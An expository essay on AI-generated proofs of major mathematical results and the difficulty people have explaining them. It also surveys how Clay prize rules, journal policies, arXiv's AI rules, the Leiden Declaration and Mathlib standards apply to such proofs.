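Requiring a person to read every proof wouldn't guarantee understanding either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes an example from his first year of graduate school. His adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about the limits of simple circuits. After many hours, Fortnow felt he had checked every step. Sipser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. He didn't really understand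 the lemma until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

### Using a theorem before anyone can explain it

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to treating personal understanding as the whole purpose of research. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He wants more public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries.

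Rabin's random test for primes shows what a theorem can contribute immediately. In 1990, Eric Bach proved that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every composite number n has a witness no larger than

2(ln n)².

Someone can therefore try every number up to this limit instead of picking numbers at random. For a 40-digit n, that means at most about 17,000 trials, far fewer than trial division could take. If no witness turns up, n is prime, and the method leaves no chance of error. This conclusion depended on an unproved hypothesis until November 2026, and people can now rely on it without understanding Alpöge's proof. The gain is modest because since 2002 mathematicians have had a slower test that needs no such hypothesis.

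Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it well enough to apply it. To use the prime test, people only need to understand the theorem's statement. Campante's point applies better to a researcher who wants to adapt the proof's method to another family of L-functions.

Mathematicians and computer scientists have long used theorems before they had good explanations of them. The PCP theorem says, roughly, that any proof can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen places will probably notice if it is wrong. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof from the 1990s, despite having heard its authors lecture on it. Irit Dinur published a much simpler proof in 2007. In between, researchers used the theorem to show that many optimisation problems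 are hard to solve even approximately. If they had waited for the simpler proof, they would have lost more than a decade of results.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI produced a more recent test in October 2026. In the problem 3-SAT, a logical formula is a list of conditions, each containing three variables or negated variables, and the task is to decide whether setting each of the formula's n variables to "true" or "false" can make it true. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

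On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, with a Lean proof. The number of steps is 2 raised to a power of about

n · log log n / √(log n),

ignoring constants. Since log log n grows much more slowly than √(log n), this power eventually falls below cn however small c is. Anthropic soon published its own refutation.

By 28 October, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted proofs that were simpler because they did not aim for the best possible running time. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, and he recommended O'Donnell's paper to anyone who wanted to understand why. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification.

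Other researchers were already working out the consequences. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published results had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. They propose relying on a weaker hypothesis, which rules out algorithms that take 2 to the power nᶜ steps, for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithm is too slow to refute it.

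Suppose a researcher can turn any formula of size s into a graph with s² points, so that solving a problem about the graph also solves the formula. An algorithm that solved the problem on graphs with N points in 2 to the power N⁰·⁴⁹ steps would then solve 3-SAT in about 2 to the power s⁰·⁹⁸ steps. Under the weaker hypothesis this is impossible, so the graph problem is still hard. To make this repair, the researcher needs to know how fast the new algorithm is, but not why it works.

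Studying the algorithm itself led to other results. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines how large a formula must be before the new approach beats the best older one. Under a simplified model of running time, algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the refutation has no practical use for solving formulas. The paper also modifies the method to count how many choices satisfy each possible number of conditions, which refutes a further hypothesis. This second refutation already followed from the first by a known argument, but neither company's paper had mentioned it.

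The episode supports both sides of the argument. Researchers could use the theorem before they understood its proof, but those who studied the proof learned the method's limits and what else it could do. Explanation came quickly, partly because experts could reconstruct the idea in a short paper. Even so, in late October the online archive Hexagon labelled Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), as understood by humans only in "some parts".

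### Where the Riemann explanations stop

Explaining the Riemann proof is going more slowly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide made within days of the release, divides the proof into 14 components and summarises the argument in three steps:

1. A certain combination of sums over primes grows hardly faster than √x throughout arbitrarily late ranges, from Y to Y^(3/2).
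2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than one half would be incompatible with this bound, so there are no such zeros.
3. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of the line with real part one half, so there are none to the left of it either.

The second and third steps use ideas that number theorists know well, and Lean has separately checked that the bound implies the hypothesis. The difficulty is in the first step, for which the guide refers readers to particular lines of the code.

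The other two main accounts leave a gap in much the same place. Rubinstein works through the simplest case of the construction and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, but leaves his thirteen hypotheses unproved. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. Holtz says that the paper does not derive one of the arithmetic bounds it needs. These accounts show how the bound leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't yet explain why the bound holds.

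After two weeks, it is too early to call this a failure. People have written expositions of other long AI proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists a 108-page manuscript, produced by Claude under Alpöge's direction, that constructs complex geometric structures on the six-dimensional sphere. It also lists a self-contained exposition by Engel and a Lean formalisation by B. Alexeev.

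A theorem can be true and useful even if mathematicians make little progress for decades in explaining why it holds, as happened with the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups.

### Whether AI-written explanations count

AI systems may do much of the explaining. Rubinstein drafted his guide with three of them. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité also asks language models to explain mathematics he doesn't know. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026) describes how he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because they tend to make the same errors.

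Tao sees a danger in explanations that read too smoothly. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where they should slow down. AI systems can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young mathematician, Tao worked through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought. Human authors can also describe their false starts, whereas AI companies usually keep a model's working private.

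These are reasons to test an explanation, but they don't show that AI can't write a good one. If a mathematician learns from an AI-written guide why the Riemann bound holds, can answer questions about it and use the idea on another problem, then somebody understands the proof. Tao's requirement of an expert-level talk would be a reasonable test, particularly if the audience asked questions as Sipser did. A formal proof makes AI explanations safer, because readers can check a doubtful claim against the code. An explanation that only other AI systems could use would extend the methods, as Rav wanted, but it would not satisfy Thurston.

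### Who will write the explanations

Mathematicians have usually given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, describes one effect of this in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He announced what he considers his best theorem in an informal remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He had already left academia to start a company, and he never wrote the proof down. He hoped a younger mathematician would, but later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so.

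Thurston had a similar experience on a larger scale. In the 1970s, he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began leaving the field. He thought people stayed away because his papers were too hard for newcomers and because they expected him to prove the best remaining theorems himself. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching the background, and many others joined him. An AI company that releases hundreds of theorems at once could cause mathematicians to leave several fields, as they left foliations.

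In the same April essay, Bessis imagined an AI laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and urged mathematicians to decide in advance what they would say. Bessis (2026) recounts in *Beyond the theorem economy* that he reread this passage while preparing a talk in Paris on 18 November. Alpöge released the real proof two days later.

Sophie Huiberts thinks that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), Huiberts says that authors must at least identify which steps are new and which are known, and criticises OpenAI for neglecting this in its October release. Companies could afford to do much more. But Arpan Sadhukhan, in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), fears that brilliant results will accumulate while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability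 to understand them. Companies can't solve that problem by publishing better papers, because people still have to want to read them.

Campante expects the opposite, that experts who can work out what an AI system has done may become more valuable. The quick response to the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly supports this, but that problem was famous, and experts could simplify the argument in days. The missing part of the Riemann explanation could take a young number theorist years. Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and putting results into their best form. Without such a change, that number theorist might clearly explain a theorem that everyone already accepts, then struggle to persuade a hiring committee that the work counts as research.

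## The rules of journals, prize bodies and archives

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without anyone's permission, but a proof of it must meet written rules to be published in a journal or win a prize. Most of these rules are designed for a paper that somebody has written and other people can read, so they are hard to apply to a proof that exists only as checked code.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules

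The Clay Mathematics Institute still uses the rules its board adopted in September 2018, according to Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*. The full text, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), sets four conditions for an award:

1. A "qualifying outlet" has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
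3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
4. The solution answers the question in Clay's official description of the problem.

The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't accept solutions directly from their authors. Solutions must be published in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute with a named editorial board and a published process by which experts verify papers.

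A Lean archive posted online doesn't meet the first condition. Clay can relax its requirements for the outlet if experts in the field advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and the checks on the Riemann proof would justify that advice. But the other conditions would still apply. The two-year wait starts with the qualifying publication, not the announcement, so it hasn't started for the Riemann proof. Even if a journal had published the proof in December 2026, Clay couldn't award the prize before December 2028.

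Clay judges general acceptance by looking at articles and books by independent researchers, conferences that discuss the solution, and other awards it has won. An event like Jack Thorne's lecture in Cambridge could count. If Clay then thinks a solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, and makes its own decision after reading their report. The decision is final. Clay doesn't explain it to the solver and normally keeps the deliberations confidential for 50 years.

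Clay is therefore the final arbiter of who gets the prize, but not of whether the theorem is true. It can withhold a prize because it can't decide whom to credit, even if nobody doubts the proof. It also considers whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published work, and can include the author of that work in the award. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) pointed to this rule after OpenAI's announcement, because the proof built on some earlier work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The rules use the words "person", "solvers" and "heirs", but give no guidance on how to treat a solution found by a company's software.

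Clay has awarded only one of the seven prizes, for the Poincaré conjecture. *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026), from the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞, describes how long this took. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003. As they checked it, Bruce Kleiner and John Lott wrote detailed notes, which a journal published in 2008, and John Morgan and Gang Tian explained the proof in a 2007 book. Clay awarded the prize in March 2010, and Perelman declined it. Other people could likewise write the readable version of the Riemann proof, since the current rules don't say who has to write the version that a qualifying outlet publishes. But Kleiner and Lott started from papers that experts could follow, even if slowly.

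### What Clay said about Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI released its proof, said the problem had "apparently been settled". Clay hoped that studying the proof would lead to new human understanding, and described its own process as "deliberately unhurried".

In its 4 December statement on the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute said Levent Alpöge had announced that a proof "had been found and formally verified", and it raised no doubt about the formal check. It wrote that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. Clay acknowledged that it had written its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but said that their principles, which concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remained valid.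 It announced no change to the rules and no date for a decision.

Clay's rules require general acceptance and at least two years of "rigorous examination", and let Clay decide what both terms mean. The word "understanding" doesn't appear in them. Many mathematicians already accept the Riemann hypothesis because of the machine checks, so a proof could in principle gain general acceptance without anyone being able to explain it. In its December statement, however, Clay treats acceptance as a result of understanding. It has the authority to read its rules this way, but it hasn't said how many people must understand a proof, how well, or whether they may rely on Lean for the hardest part.

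In support of this reading, Gamburd points out that publication used to announce a result, identify the people who had contributed to it and demonstrate that they understood it, all at once. He imagines a prize committee asked to certify a proof that none of its members has followed. If Clay rewarded the Riemann code as it stands, it would be paying for the announcement without the understanding that used to accompany it.

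Clay's public list of problems also shows how far recognition can lag behind proof. When 科学なるほど新聞 checked the list in November, Navier–Stokes was marked "Active" and the Riemann hypothesis was still marked "Unsolved".

### Journals and computer-assisted proofs

The *Annals of Mathematics*, which published Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, treats a computer-assisted proof as having two parts. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) attributes this policy to a decision that the computer parts of such proofs are essentially uncheckable. The editors' statement, on the journal's *Editorial Board* page, limits the policy to exceptionally important theorems. Referees check the human part, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors, for example by repeating calculations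 or writing "surveyable" code. The editors call code surveyable if an interested person can readily check that it is "essentially operating as claimed".

The editors' statement is still on the journal's website and doesn't mention proof assistants. It suits a program like Hales's, which readers had to trust because nothing else checked its output, but it is unclear how it applies to a formal proof. The Riemann proof easily passes if "surveyable" applies to the checker, whose code people can read, but fails if it applies to all 17 million lines.

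The larger obstacle at the *Annals* is that the editors print only the human part, and Alpöge's four-page note made no sense to experts. A polished version of Rubinstein's guide might fit the policy better. The guide reduces the central bound to thirteen hypotheses, so it could serve as the human part, with the Lean proof of those hypotheses as the computer part. The editors would have to decide whether to publish a paper that explains the easier half of an argument and leaves the harder half to the Lean proof.

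Annals of Mathematics has a separate policy on AI in its *Submission Guidelines*, which require every manuscript to include a declaration of AI use. If an AI tool contributed an idea or a proof, the authors should describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. Authors must be human and take full responsibility for the paper, including its correctness and citations. Acuaviva and Acuaviva had already done much of this for their Banach space results. They explained which proofs the model had generated, put the original outputs online, and took responsibility for the versions they had checked and edited.

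Alpöge could answer for the correctness of the Riemann proof by pointing to the checks, though he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. He would find it harder to specify where Claude's ideas appear, and he couldn't reliably tell a referee why a particular step was needed.

The American Mathematical Society publishes several leading journals. Its *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) asks authors to give enough detail for experts to validate a proof and for independent researchers to examine all relevant calculations. It leaves the exact standard to each research community, but recommends complete descriptions of algorithms and access to software. The Riemann release already meets the recommendation on software access. The guidelines also raise the long-term stability of the places where authors store their code as an issue.

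None of these policies covers how a referee should review a formal proof. On his blog, Mathematics and Computation (2013), the logician Andrej Bauer argued that running a proof checker isn't enough, because the code contains the proofs and proofs are an essential part of a paper. Referees could reasonably review a few thousand lines written by the paper's authors, but for most AI-generated code they could examine only the definitions and the main statements.

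A formal proof doesn't guarantee a quick decision either. In slides for a talk at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, Riehl describes an 87-page paper that came with a library of proofs checked in the proof assistant Agda. She and her co-authors submitted it in September 2024 and were still waiting for a referee's report. The delay may have had nothing to do with the code, but someone still had to find time to judge the paper's interest and exposition.

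### arXiv's rules on AI-written papers

Mathematicians usually post papers on the online archive arXiv before journals referee them. arXiv's volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't check proofs, so a paper's appearance there is not evidence that its theorem is true. arXiv lets authors use AI as a tool, asks them to report any significant use, and holds them responsible for everything in the paper. Since 2026, authors have risked a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they posted unchecked AI output (CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence would typically be a nonexistent reference, or a leftover instruction in the model's output to fill in the real numbers.

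After the suspension, an author can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. The announcement, as quoted by The Aperiodical, justifies the penalty by saying that if authors didn't check the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That inference is sensible for a written proof, but not for a complete formal proof, which other people can check. arXiv could still suspend the author over a fake reference in the text.

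One criticism of the penalty is that it cannot be enforced (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*). The Decoder reports that some researchers worried about selective enforcement, or that people falsely listed as co-authors might be punished for papers they had never seen. The rule also catches only visible carelessness, so an author who deletes the model's remarks and corrects its references can still post a wrong proof that nobody has read.

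arXiv tried to limit the number of papers as well. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a cap on submissions from 1 October, calling it a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to 闻乐 (2026), each person may submit two papers a month, and a rejected paper counts towards the limit because moderators have already spent time on it. An author can also have no more than three submissions in progress at once, a rule that dates from 2024.

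The total rose despite the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counts 42,000 new papers in October. The total might have risen further without the cap, but most authors never submit more than two papers a month, so the limit doesn't affect them. It matters more for mass production, since one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at the permitted rate. The limit didn't affect OpenAI, however, because it had released the manuscripts itself.

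### The Leiden Declaration

About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at the Lorentz Center in September 2025 to discuss mechanised mathematics. Sixteen participants and colleagues then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. It had more than 130 signatories that day and now has 4,445. The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* names Peter Scholze as a signatory.

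The declaration says that proofs give mathematicians both certainty and an understanding of why a theorem is true, and that nobody should, in principle, need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. It warns that AI can produce convincing but wrong proofs, and that formal proofs can mislead people when the code doesn't match the mathematics it is supposed to express.

On verification, they mainly recommend that authors disclose the tools they used, provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", and keep sole responsibility for correctness and citations. They want mathematical organisations to hold automated results to standards that address the tools' risks. These might include a human description of the central arguments, formal verification, or outside review before submission. They also want results to appear in peer-reviewed venues, and say that press releases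 and blog posts can't replace peer review or scrutiny by the community.

The declaration therefore makes no exception for a proof that exists only as code. Alpöge's release allowed unusually thorough public scrutiny, but it lacks the peer-reviewed paper and the human description of the argument. However, the declaration is not binding, and it leaves each organisation to decide when formal verification is appropriate.

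The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which represents the world's national mathematical organisations, endorsed the declaration. Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that human judgement must guide the future of mathematical research. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and an institute for computer-aided reasoning directed by Jeremy Avigad also endorsed it. The institute called the recommendations "intentionally modest". The London Mathematical Society's notice, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, summarises the declaration, but the society isn't on its list of endorsers.

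Mathematicians can support the declaration without agreeing with all of it. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* quotes the IMU's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, as saying he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, recalls on his site Silicon Reckoner that the group's members had extremely varied relations to AI. The declaration also covers military uses of mathematics, surveillance, energy use and the regulation of AI companies, so a mathematician could want compulsory disclosure and formal proofs but disagree with it on those subjects.

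Journals have a practical reason to welcome common standards. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's Committee on Publishing, told *Scientific American* that AI can be extremely useful, but that this benefit is becoming small compared with "the huge mess around it". Authorship is another problem. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls OpenAI's proof a milestone, but notes that the paper names the company as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together. The *Annals* requires human authors, so it couldn't accept a paper in that form.

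### Mathlib and the proposal to formalise all of mathematics

Every contribution to Mathlib must pass Lean's check, and reviewers must then agree that the definitions are right and that others can build on the code. Alpöge's original archive is more than six times the size of Mathlib, so reviewers couldn't review it in the usual way. They could take useful lemmas from it, or from the compact edition, one piece at a time.

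In October, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues proposed a coordinated effort to formalise almost all definitions, theorems and proofs. They want AI systems to check their own reasoning with Lean as they work, using a library good enough to support new research. But they think formal code has little value if nobody uses it. In February, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The team already working on the eight-dimensional case tried to clean up the company's code, found that this wasn't worth the effort, and threw the code away. Buzzard is also continuing his own formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem despite Anthropic's formalisation.

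Besides wasted money, they fear that a rushed effort could discourage good research and disrupt the habits that researchers depend on, and they think a large failure could set the field back decades. They don't explain every step, but David Bessis's unpublished theorem suggests one way this could happen. Once a company has announced that it has formalised a subject, a young mathematician may get no credit for doing the work properly, even if nobody can use the company's version.

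This argument applies mainly to theorems that people already believed. Avigad and colleagues make an exception for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, since they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible but the Lean code left little doubt about the result. Poor code can also be a starting point for better code, as the compact edition of the Riemann proof shows. Mathlib's standards are therefore suitable for deciding what to put in a shared library, but too demanding for deciding whether a theorem is proved.

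### Where the rules conflict or leave gaps

The table compares the rules that apply to research papers.

| | Correctness check | Human reading | Disclosure of AI use | Responsibility for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay Mathematics Institute | Refereed publication, two years of examination and a committee | Required | Not in the rules | Not in the rules |
| *Annals of Mathematics* | Refereeing, and a review of how the authors guarded against computer errors | Required for the human part | Compulsory | Human authors |
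| arXiv | None beyond moderation | Authors must check AI output | Required if use is significant | Authors |
| Leiden Declaration (advice only) | Peer review, with formal verification when appropriate | Recommended | Recommended | Human authors |

Under these rules, the Riemann proof cannot yet qualify for the Clay prize. Clay requires a refereed publication, the *Annals* requires a human part that referees can check, and nobody can yet write one that covers the whole argument. Clay could relax its rules about where the proof must be published, but it also wants the understanding that a paper would provide.

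The rules also send more work to the same few referees. An author suspended from arXiv must have later papers refereed before posting them, and the Leiden authors want AI companies to publish in refereed venues too. If OpenAI had followed that advice and sent its 722 manuscripts to journals, it would have worsened the shortage of referees.

No policy in the table covers a direct conflict between a referee and a proof checker, or specifies who should write the challenge file and which checkers to run. The reporting checklist in *From Solvers to Research* could fill some of these gaps. It separates the evidence about a result into six parts, including whether the formal statement matches the intended one, what the checker covered, what people contributed and whether the result is new.

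### Arguments for and against stricter rules

Journals could require a complete formal proof for every AI-generated theorem. This would move most of the work of checking from unpaid referees to the people who submit the papers. It would also have stopped the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October. Companies can now produce formal proofs quickly, so the requirement is more reasonable than it was a year ago.

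But the rule would favour fields that Mathlib already covers well and authors who can afford the computing. An editor who trusted the code without reading its main statement could also accept a paper like the one on Lech's conjecture, whose Lean code proves only a corollary. And if the rule applied only to papers that disclose AI use, authors would have a reason to hide that use, as some already do.

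A second possible rule is that a person must be able to explain the proof. In a discussion among Lean users in November 2025, Terence Tao interpreted Emily Riehl's proposed norm for AI-written proofs as a way to make sure that new papers keep producing understanding as well as proofs, even when no human author has gained that understanding by finding the argument. Such a rule would also give referees someone to question and discourage people from submitting work they can't judge.

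The harm done by requiring an explanation depends on what the institution withholds until it gets one. Clay's delay does little harm, because mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis while they wait for the prize decision. A journal's refusal affects the scholarly record more, because until a paper exists, researchers who rely on the theorem have to cite a code archive, which will last only as long as somebody hosts it.
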